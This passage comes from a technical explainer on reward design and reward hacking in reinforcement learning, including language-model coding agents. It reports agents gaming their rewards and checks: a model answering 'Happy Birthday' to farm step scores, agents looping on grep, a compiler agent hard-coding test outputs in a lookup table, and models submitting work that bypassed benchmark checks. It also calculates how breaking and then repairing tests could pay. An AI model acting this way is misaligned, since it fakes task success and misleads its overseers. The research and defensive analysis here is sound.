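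| Method | Success measure during training | What else the designer supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | Needed | A weight, usually found by search | The best weight can change during training |
| HEPO | Needed, for two policies | Nothing beyond the two rewards | The baseline may be hacking its reward |
| Success target | Needed | The required success rate | No help before the first success |
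| ELLA | Needed at the end of each episode | A check for each subtask and a small enough bonus | Failed episodes keep their bonuses |
| Inverse reward design | Not needed | A model of the training environment and a set of possible rewards | Hacks that already work in training |

In a simulator, a program can usually check success by reading the objects' positions, but a real robot needs extra sensors or a person to judge each episode. HEPO also has to keep two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues expect to be an obstacle for large language models.

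A vision-language model can replace the success measure on some tasks, but not all. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that the one existing method that relied on such a model to judge success gave less consistent results on humanoid robots and on robots that assist patients. The researchers suspect video doesn't show enough in these tasks. For example, it can't show how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm.

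Agents may also be able to hack the success measure. The same researchers examined 67 trained policies. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling on a simulated humanoid, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. If HEPO used that benchmark reward as its task reward, raising α would strengthen the agent's incentive to move in these unnatural ways.

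## Rewarding milestones when training language-model agents

A language-model agent that repairs software may search files, edit code and run tests for a hundred turns before a final check shows whether the repair works. A reward given only for a working repair is therefore very sparse, so designers also reward milestones, which are intermediate results that a program can check.

Much of this training compares a model's attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model tries a task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the attempt's advantage. In the basic version, every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails with the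 same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### What designers now combine

Yang and colleagues sort the sources of reward into learned models, fixed rules and language models that act as judges. Designers mix these freely, and each has its own shortcut that lets an agent earn reward without doing the real work.

| Part of the reward | What the program checks | A cheap way to earn it |
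|---|---|---|
| Format | The output matches a required pattern | Write well-formed but useless output |
| Tool calls | The call runs without an error | Repeat a harmless command |
| Files found | The agent has seen a relevant file | Open every file |
| Passed tests | How many of the task's tests pass | Break tests, then repair them |
| Reasoning steps | A trained model's score for each step | Add easy steps |
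| Rubric items | A language model's verdict on each criterion | Write a long answer that mentions everything |

### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the lowest of these scores instead of their sum. Steps after the worst one get no credit, since they can't change the minimum.

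Suppose a solution has four steps, the third of which contains an error, and there is no discounting:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Chooses a method | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the error | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the error gets positive credit because the step after it scores well. The sum also rewards padding. If the model restates the problem two more times at 0.9 each, the total rises from 1.8 to 3.6, which is more than the 2.4 a correct solution would earn with three steps of 0.8. If the minimum is used instead, the padded solution still earns −0.6 and the correct one earns 0.8.

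Using the minimum doesn't require a new training algorithm. Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), and the existing code then adds up the results. With T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the error in the example gets over 99.99% of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to almost exactly −0.6.

In one real example of this failure, a nine-step answer had three planning steps followed by six steps of a flawed solution. Summing the rewards gave the first planning step a credit of 2.54 and the first solution step a credit of −0.17, although the scoring model had given that solution step 0.90. Training on such credits teaches a model to plan without solving the problem.

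The main experiment trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 one 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, the same model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only correct final answers were rewarded. It also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps it needed with final-answer rewards.

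Scoring a solution by its weakest step only delayed reward hacking, however. At training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a single harmless step that scores 0.9 earns a higher reward than a real solution whose weakest step scores 0.8. The scoring model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect that nothing follows it.

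Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. It also raised average accuracy to 53.3%, but all of that gain came from one contest, AMC23, so the stability is the more convincing benefit. Training still failed in a run that used this mixture but doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began producing long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer, and the run collapsed within five training steps. When the researchers gave no reward for answers that a program flagged as repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

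### Counting step rewards only after a good outcome

Rewards for tool calls can fail in the same way. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software projects. Each attempt ended when the model submitted or after 15 turns. Each turn earned 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and 0.2 for using the command line, the editor or the submit tool. The outcome reward was 10 if the repair passed the tests, 0 if it failed them, −1 if the model submitted without changing anything, and −2 if the model never submitted.

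| Behaviour | Step rewards | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a working repair on turn 8 | 3.2 | 10 | 13.2 |
| Submits a failed repair on turn 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Submits no change on turn 8 | 3.2 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Runs searches for all 15 turns | 6.0 | −2 | 4.0 |

On these figures, submitting a repair on turn 8 earns more than searching until the turns run out only if the repair works more than 8% of the time. Before this training, the model solved 0.2% of the test tasks. After 100 training steps on the sum of all the rewards, the share of attempts that ended in a submission had fallen from 47.6% to 1.4%. The agent kept running the text-search command *grep* until it had no turns left. In one example, it kept looking for a file whose location the bug report had already given. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is also a learning trap, because a working repair would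 have earned far more.

Their solution is a gate that counts step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, an agent reached it by submitting some change to the code. An agent that searches endlessly now earns −2. Read literally, their formula would also withhold step rewards from a failed repair, but their account of the thresholds allows those rewards. Unlike ELLA, which takes bonuses back after a success, the gate withholds them after a bad outcome.

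With the gate, 93.8% of attempts ended in a submission after 75 training steps, falling to 80.6% after 100. But at step 75, the agent had changed code before submitting in only 22.4% of attempts, compared with 19.6% before training. About three quarters of the submissions therefore contained no code changes, and the share of bugs repaired stayed at 0.2%. The agent also still has a reason to take unnecessary turns, since a failed repair earns 6.0 on turn 15 but only 3.2 on turn 8.

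A stricter gate removes more of these incentives but gives less guidance. When Sun and colleagues required a working repair before any step reward counted, submissions and code changes increased more slowly than with a looser gate. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts almost never earns step rewards under such a gate, so its reward is sparse again.

Step rewards are less useful for a stronger model. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, rebuilt the gated method and tried it on a model that already solved 53.6% of the same benchmark. Training raised this to 57.9% with gated rewards and 58.2% with GRPO, which used the final outcome and a small penalty for bad format.

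### Milestones from changes in the environment

Milestones can measure changes in the task itself, unlike rewards for tool calls, which measure activity. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced BEACON, which detects such changes with hand-written rules. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, milestones include picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they include moving to a page closer to the right product.

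BEACON cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. An action taken j steps before the milestone earns 0.95ʲ times a fixed reward, and actions after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON compares these rewards only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a mistake late in the task doesn't reduce the credit this comparison gives to good early actions. It then adds the usual advantage for final success.

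Partial success is common enough for milestone rewards to matter. In ALFWorld, 39–47% of attempts during GRPO training reached at least one milestone and then failed. BEACON raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate there from 72.8% under GRPO to 91.4%, and from 53.5% to 92.9% on the longest tasks. In WebShop, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 75.6%. All runs used one random seed and evaluations of 128 episodes, but sampling error in the evaluations can't explain gains this large.

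When Wang and colleagues trained agents on the milestones alone, without the advantage for final success, the ALFWorld success rate fell to 23.4%, far below that of GRPO without milestones. They explain that agents can learn to reach milestones in ways that make the task fail later. In WebShop, where reaching the milestones usually leads to the right purchase, the rate fell only to 67.9%.

A designer who copies this method should count each milestone only once per attempt. Otherwise an agent could drop an object and pick it up again, creating a two-step segment with an average reward of 0.975. If other attempts took five steps for the corresponding segment, their average would be 0.905, so the loop would look better. The designer also has to rewrite the detectors for every new environment.

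*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers the milestones instead. It merges eight attempts at a task into one map of the states visited. It then looks for states that successful attempts passed through, and favours those with a success rate above the group's average. If half of all attempts succeed, but three of the four that passed through a certain state do, that state's success rate is 25 percentage points above average. States that recur, but only in failed attempts, count as traps. The agent gains credit for moving towards milestones and loses credit for moving towards traps.

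MileGPO rewards an agent for getting closer to a milestone but doesn't penalize it for moving away, like the one-sided reward that made agents loop in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid test. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this can change which policy is best. MileGPO probably limits the damage by not adding up an action's future milestone credits. It compares each action with others taken from the same state, partly by how close they bring the agent to a successful end, so turning back tends to score worse than carrying on.

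On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, MileGPO succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the researchers' rerun of GraphGPO, the method it extends. In WebShop, MileGPO succeeded 78.6% of the time and the rerun of GraphGPO 74.8%, although GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.7%. When MileGPO treated all the inferred milestones as equally reliable, it succeeded 89.7% of the time in ALFWorld and 73.8% in WebShop, slightly worse than the reruns of GraphGPO, which uses no milestones. A state can lie on a successful path by coincidence, and rewarding it then adds noise. MileGPO also finds no milestones for a task until at least one attempt succeeds.

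### Paying for files found and tests repaired

SWE-MILE applies potential differences to software. For bug repair, its potential has two parts. One is the share of relevant files that the agent has seen, where the relevant files come from the dataset's own notes or from a known correct repair. A file counts 0.2 when its name appears in search results and 1 when the agent reads its contents. The program keeps the highest value so far, so rereading a file earns nothing. The other part depends on the tests:

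test potential = share of failing tests now repaired − 0.1 if any working test is broken − 0.5 × share of working tests broken

The total potential is 0.05 times the file part plus 0.2 times the test part, and the reward for each action is the change it causes in this total. Opening every file can therefore add at most 0.05 to the reward. After each edit, the program runs the tests on a separate copy of the project while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds per attempt on average.

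Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on two sets of real bugs:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| SWE-MILE without milestone rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% |
| SWE-MILE without test rewards | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-MILE without file rewards | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% |

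The milestone rewards thus account for a gain of about four and a half points on each set. The agent also needed an average of 82 turns on the first set, compared with 114 under GRPO. Increasing the weight of either potential beyond a moderate level made results worse. These results are for small models, and the researchers list Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Can breaking and repairing tests pay?

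Cui and colleagues write that rewards based on potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking", because an agent that breaks a test on purpose loses reward before it can regain any by repairing the test. For bug repair, the loss and gain do cancel. Breaking one of 100 working tests reduces the reward by 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.005) = 0.021, and repairing it adds 0.021.

For a harder task, writing a whole software package from a description, they changed the rule. Each additional passing test earns 0.1, but the program limits the change it counts at any one step to a loss of six tests or a gain of three. An agent that breaks many tests at once and repairs them three at a time then comes out ahead:

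| Tests broken in one step | Penalty | Total reward for repairs | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 60 | −0.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

A single syntax error can break 60 tests, so the last row is plausible. But the program scores consecutive edits to the same files together, so the agent would have to spread its edits over different files. If it did, the claim would be false for the sum of the rewards.

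Whether an agent would learn the trick depends on how training assigns credit. An ordinary algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow, so breaking 12 tests would get +0.6 and become more likely. SWE-MILE instead gives each action its own reward plus a small share of later ones:

credit at step t = rₜ + 0.2 × (0.9rₜ₊₁ + 0.9²rₜ₊₂ + …)

If the repairs follow immediately, the step that breaks 12 tests gets

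−0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) = −0.41

so these rewards discourage it. Even if the agent broke an unlimited number of tests and repaired three per step for ever, the later rewards would add at most 0.54, leaving −0.06. The protection comes from the small share of later rewards, and the margin is thin. With 0.95 in place of 0.9, breaking 45 tests at once and repairing them over the next 15 steps would give the breaking step a positive credit.

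This backward credit also keeps the penalty for breaking a test and the reward for repairing it from cancelling exactly. If the agent breaks a test and repairs it on the next step, the breaking step gets back 18% of its penalty. The two steps together earn about 0.004, which is too little to matter much.

The upper limit also favours splitting up work, since an edit that makes 30 tests pass earns 0.3 while ten edits that each fix three earn 3.0. There is no sign that the agents exploited any of this. Splitting up work or breaking and repairing tests would have made attempts longer, but on one benchmark for writing whole packages, SWE-MILE's agent took 90 turns on average and GRPO's took 124. A safer way to limit the reward for large jumps would be to take the square root of the number of passing tests before taking differences, so that breaking and repairing tests would cancel out again.

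### Rubric items

Where no test can check the result, as with medical advice or a written report, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the criteria met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

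where the bias covers such things as a preference for long answers, for flattery, or for answers that vouch for their own correctness. Suppose a concise answer has a quality of 0.6 and gains 0.1 from bias. A padded version with a quality of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3 scores 0.8 against 0.7, so training favours the worse answer.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of padding among the main forms of rubric hacking, because longer answers easily meet criteria such as completeness. Agents also exploit loose wording by meeting a criterion literally while missing its point. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2026 studies in which models learned to satisfy a rubric literally while their answers got worse overall, and in which they exploited the judge's biases.

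Rubrics can still help when the final outcome also counts. Cui and colleagues reimplemented SWE-TRACE, which adds rubric scores to the test result. Their version solved 60.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO, although its attempts were slightly longer, at 117 turns against 114.

One proposed defence is *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. The model never trains on the same rubric twice, so it is harder to tailor answers to one fixed list. But if the reward is a plain weighted sum and every criterion is equally likely to be left out, a criterion that is easy to fake keeps its share of the average reward. Removing the incentive to fake it requires rewriting the criterion, which *RubricArmor* tries to do before training begins.

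## Checking the reward before, during and after training

The cheapest check needs no training. The designer imagines a few episodes, ranks them from best to worst and computes the return of each. If a worse episode has a higher return than a better one, the reward has a fault. Here are four imagined episodes for the parcel robot, in the designer's order, with their returns under three rewards:

| Imagined episode, best first | Original bonuses | Pick-up bonus given once | Final reward only |
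|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel at step 50 | 7.69 | 7.69 | 6.05 |
| Picks up the parcel and stands still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the parcel and picks it up again every 10 steps | 9.46 | 0.90 | 0 |

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (a trajectory is the record of one episode):

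score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of episodes that are in the same order in the designer's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the designer's. The score is 1 if the two rankings fully agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

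The original bonuses score 0, because three of the six pairs agree and three disagree. Giving the pick-up bonus only once raises the score to 0.55, and using the final reward alone raises it to 0.71. The final reward scores below 1 because it gives all three failures the same return, which makes it hard to learn from, but an agent can't hack it with any of them. A designer should therefore look at which pairs disagree as well as at the score, because the dangerous pairs are those in which a failure gets a higher return than a success.

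Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the episodes compared have the same distribution of starting states. Their proof covers endless episodes. If episodes end, the final potential must also be zero.

The ranking can also include gambles. In the driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward, although most people would prefer the parked one. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, which gives a score of 0.67. Gambles matter for composed rewards because some guarantees, including those of SPECTRL and ELLA, hold for single episodes but not for averages.

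In one study, 11 practitioners each chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world and could refer to an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. But the expert was a program that ranked episodes by the success measure, so no person had to produce the ranking, and it had none of a real person's inconsistencies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gave the score to practitioners who were tuning rewards by hand. Their final rewards led to higher success rates, and they reported a 30% lower mental workload, but they still went through about 40 versions.

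A ranking can reveal only the failures that someone thought to include. Without the last row of the table above, the original bonuses would get a perfect score of 1. The earlier loop calculation supplies some of the missing rows, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting others from agents partly trained on different rewards.

A program can also search for reward hacks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, each of which went through three tests before it was accepted. A reference solution had to pass the final checks, an agent that did nothing had to fail them, and a third agent tried to pass them without doing the intended work. The same tests suit a composed reward in a simulator, where the reference solution should earn the most.

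### Eight checks for driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten of these closely, usually with help from the original researchers.

| Check | Question for the designer | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a method instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of the 19 publications clearly added such terms, for example for staying near the centre of the lane |
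| Order of preference | Does the reward favour an episode that people agree is worse? | 7 of 9 rewards favoured a crash over staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often can the agent fail before doing nothing earns more? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit seen in trained agents? | A racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
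| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent did well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the reward, discount factor, length of a step and rules for ending an episode? | Only 1 of the 10 publications did so thoroughly |

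Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. If the reward favours the car that crashes, it either gives too much for covering half the distance, relative to its collision penalty, or penalises standing still too heavily. They left out discounting because they regard it as part of the training method rather than the task. For a hand-built reward, computing returns both with and without discounting is useful because the agent trains on the discounted return.

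The third check finds the success rate p at which the reward is indifferent between trying and staying put:

p = (return for staying put − return for failure) / (return for success − return for failure)

With the returns in the driving example, p is 50/60, or 83%, so a car that crashed on one trip in six would tie with a parked car. The 50% threshold at which the brick-stacking arm should release its brick is the same kind of number. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash and compared it with accident statistics. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

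Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can create a learning trap, where a beginner agent learns never to move. They recommend starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. Either way, the true reward stays fixed, and the designer can still measure the agent against it.

### How experts write wrong rewards

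Trial and error is just as common elsewhere. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used it for their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning.

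The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Success is measured by the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking is a subtask. Participants had an hour to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

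Every available algorithm could learn the game from the success measure alone, yet 97% of the participants added something to that measure. To check whether each submitted reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under it and tested whether that policy did as well as the best policy under the success measure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when the two were in opposite corners.

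One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The order looks sensible. But an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is nearly always only hungry, and earns about 0.45 per step. A rough calculation gives these averages for an agent that goes to the food, eats until it is thirsty and then returns to the water:

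| Distance from water to food | Average reward per step for fetching food | Average reward per step for staying at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.45 |

When the food is nine steps away, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. Setting the reward for being hungry but not thirsty to 0 would make fetching food the better choice at both distances.

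Booth and colleagues traced most such mistakes to the habit of scoring each situation by how good it seems. While working, 83% of the participants talked about rewards this way, giving the best situation the highest number, the worst the lowest and the others something in between. A learning algorithm adds the numbers up over time, so a mediocre situation that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this, including the one who wrote the reward above, who remarked that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water".

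The study also examined the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least with adjacent corners. It found that 68% of them had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tuned it to one learning set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each person's rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted the submitted reward as overfitted if a rejected one did much better under any of the three. One participant rejected a reward that led to about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one of these algorithms, and submitted one that led to 0.2. The criterion for overfitting is fairly easy to meet, because a single algorithm was enough and the participants' own settings didn't count.

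A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained simple agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07. With one reward, agents spent over seven times as many steps without hunger at 0.8 as at 0.99.

Overfitting and failing to encode the task are different faults. If a reward doesn't encode the task, its best policy is wrong, so better training makes the result worse. An overfitted reward may have the right best policy and still lead another algorithm into a learning trap. A designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor therefore has to test the reward again, even if its formula is unchanged.

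Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for adjusting shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, and for changing the true reward after an agent's behavior reveals a gap in the success measure. Hungry Thirsty is only one small game, but its size let Booth and colleagues compute the best policy exactly. A designer who can shrink a task to a grid can do the same and find a wrong reward in minutes.

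### Watching the parts during training

During training, the designer should plot each subtask reward separately, alongside the success rate. The total reward can be misleading on its own, as it was when the image-navigation agent found its loop.

Before training, designers can work out how much of each subtask reward the robot can earn in an episode in which it does the task as intended. A parcel robot should pick up the parcel once, so any episode with more than one pick-up bonus is worth checking. If the pick-up reward is high and the shelving reward stays at zero, designers can compare the return from the robot's behavior with the return from a delivery. If the robot's behavior earns more, it is reward hacking. If a delivery would earn more, the robot is in a learning trap. HEPO automates one such comparison, between the main policy's task return and a baseline's.

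Averages can hide a hack that has just begun. If 2% of training episodes have turned into loops, the success rate might fall from 90% to 88%, which looks like noise, but the loops would fill the top of a list sorted by reward. Watching the ten highest-reward episodes every so often is an easy way to catch them.

When an episode looks suspicious, Knox and colleagues recommend editing out the bad behaviour, changing as little else as possible, and computing both returns. Say the parcel robot drops the parcel once, picks it up 10 steps later and then delivers it. Its return is

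0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 7.86

Without the drop it is 7.69. The delivery with the drop earns more, so the reward has a loophole, even though this robot still delivers its parcel. The test also finds small loopholes that lower performance without ruining it.

A plot that shows no reward hacking doesn't guarantee that the next, larger agent won't hack its reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports sudden drops in true reward as agents got larger. Its experiments used simulations of traffic, COVID-19 policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, and the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

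One of the sudden drops occurred in a task where a car joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway kept moving fast, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. There was no sign of this behaviour in the small networks' results.

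A positive correlation between the written and true rewards doesn't rule out reward hacking. In most of these environments, the two were strongly positively correlated across episodes, even for agents that were hacking the reward. The correlation was usually somewhat lower at the end of training than near the start.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They ran an unknown policy and compared the probabilities it gave to each action as it ran with those from a trusted policy, a small network with acceptable behaviour. A large difference counted as a warning. The figures below are the chance that a detector gives a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one; guessing would give 50%. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

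| Fault in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
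| COVID-19 policy, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one fault. The two averages nearly missed the car on the slip road. Each row is based on only 10 to 23 policies, so the differences between detectors are uncertain. The approach is also inherently prone to flagging good policies, which can be just as unfamiliar as bad ones. It would probably have flagged the arm that flipped a drawer before pushing it into its cabinet. Measuring success is more reliable where the designer can do it, even on a small sample of episodes.

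### Testing the whole task on new cases

A trained policy needs to be tested on the whole task, from ordinary starting states, in situations not used to choose the reward. In the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, a designer who tested only with food and water in adjacent corners would have wrongly approved about a third of the rewards.

For coding agents, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much such a test can reveal. Their benchmark, from May 2026, has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. A held-out set, which the agent never sees, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The visible tests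 thus resemble subtask rewards, and the held-out tests stand in for the success measure. The researchers define the reward-hacking gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The experiments involved no training. Agents that were already trained wrote and revised code in a search guided by the visible score. Nearly all of them came close to a perfect visible score, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. In a fit to the larger gaps, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

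The most blatant hack came from an agent asked to write a C compiler. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

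Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately, and the features couldn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. Reward hacking doesn't have to be, but part of the gap between visible and held-out results may reflect how hard it is to combine features.

Adding tests for combinations to the visible set cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the compiler by 25 points. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier study of code for graphics processors, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, a similar gap grew with more steps. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved in real use by 26 percentage points after 10 steps, and by 58 after 100.

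Held-out tests also miss some failures. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with the help of a well-known suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the suite had contained only valid ones. For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be a locked door or a full shelf, where it should stop.

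### Do stronger agents hack more or less?

Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, whereas stronger agents did worse in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The two results are compatible, mainly because doing the task properly earns the highest score in the first but not in the second. In *SpecBench*, a program that meets the whole specification passes every visible test, and a stronger model is more likely to write one. In the traffic simulation, stopping on the slip road earned more than merging, and a stronger agent was more likely to discover this.

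The agents also learned differently. Those in the older study learned only from the faulty reward, and extra capacity went into maximising it. The coding agents had general training and a description of what the user wanted. Since weak and strong models had almost the same visible scores, the gap in *SpecBench* mostly measured how well a model could build a working system.

Deliberate cheating follows a less regular pattern. Desai and colleagues examined 1,300 attempts at their long programming tasks. In 13.8% the agent tried something that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that bypassed the checks. The share of submissions with a bypass was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, all strong models at the time. Only MiniMax M2.7, a cheaper model, had none. None of the bypasses the researchers identified earned a reward, but they could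 identify only those that left traces, so the true rates may be higher.

For a composed reward, then, a more capable agent will probably help only if completing the task earns the highest return.

### Having a model repair the reward

After finding a fault, the designer has to change the reward and train again. Language models can now do much of this work. Eureka, a method from 2023, has a language model write several reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, keeps the best one and has the model improve it. The model's only feedback from training is numbers, such as the average of each reward term, so it can't distinguish a robot that pushes a box from one that throws it.

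The Reward Design Agent, from Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, adds video. It works in rounds:

1. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks.
2. The program trains a policy on each reward and records some episodes.
3. The model watches the episodes, scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and describes what went wrong.
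4. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model revises the subtasks and the code.

In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk behind a package and push it to a goal. An early policy always succeeded, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact from whichever hand was touching the package less. The robot could then earn that reward only by pushing with both hands. This multiplier is a gate, like the one Sun and colleagues used for tool calls.

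The researchers tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. "Alignment" is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

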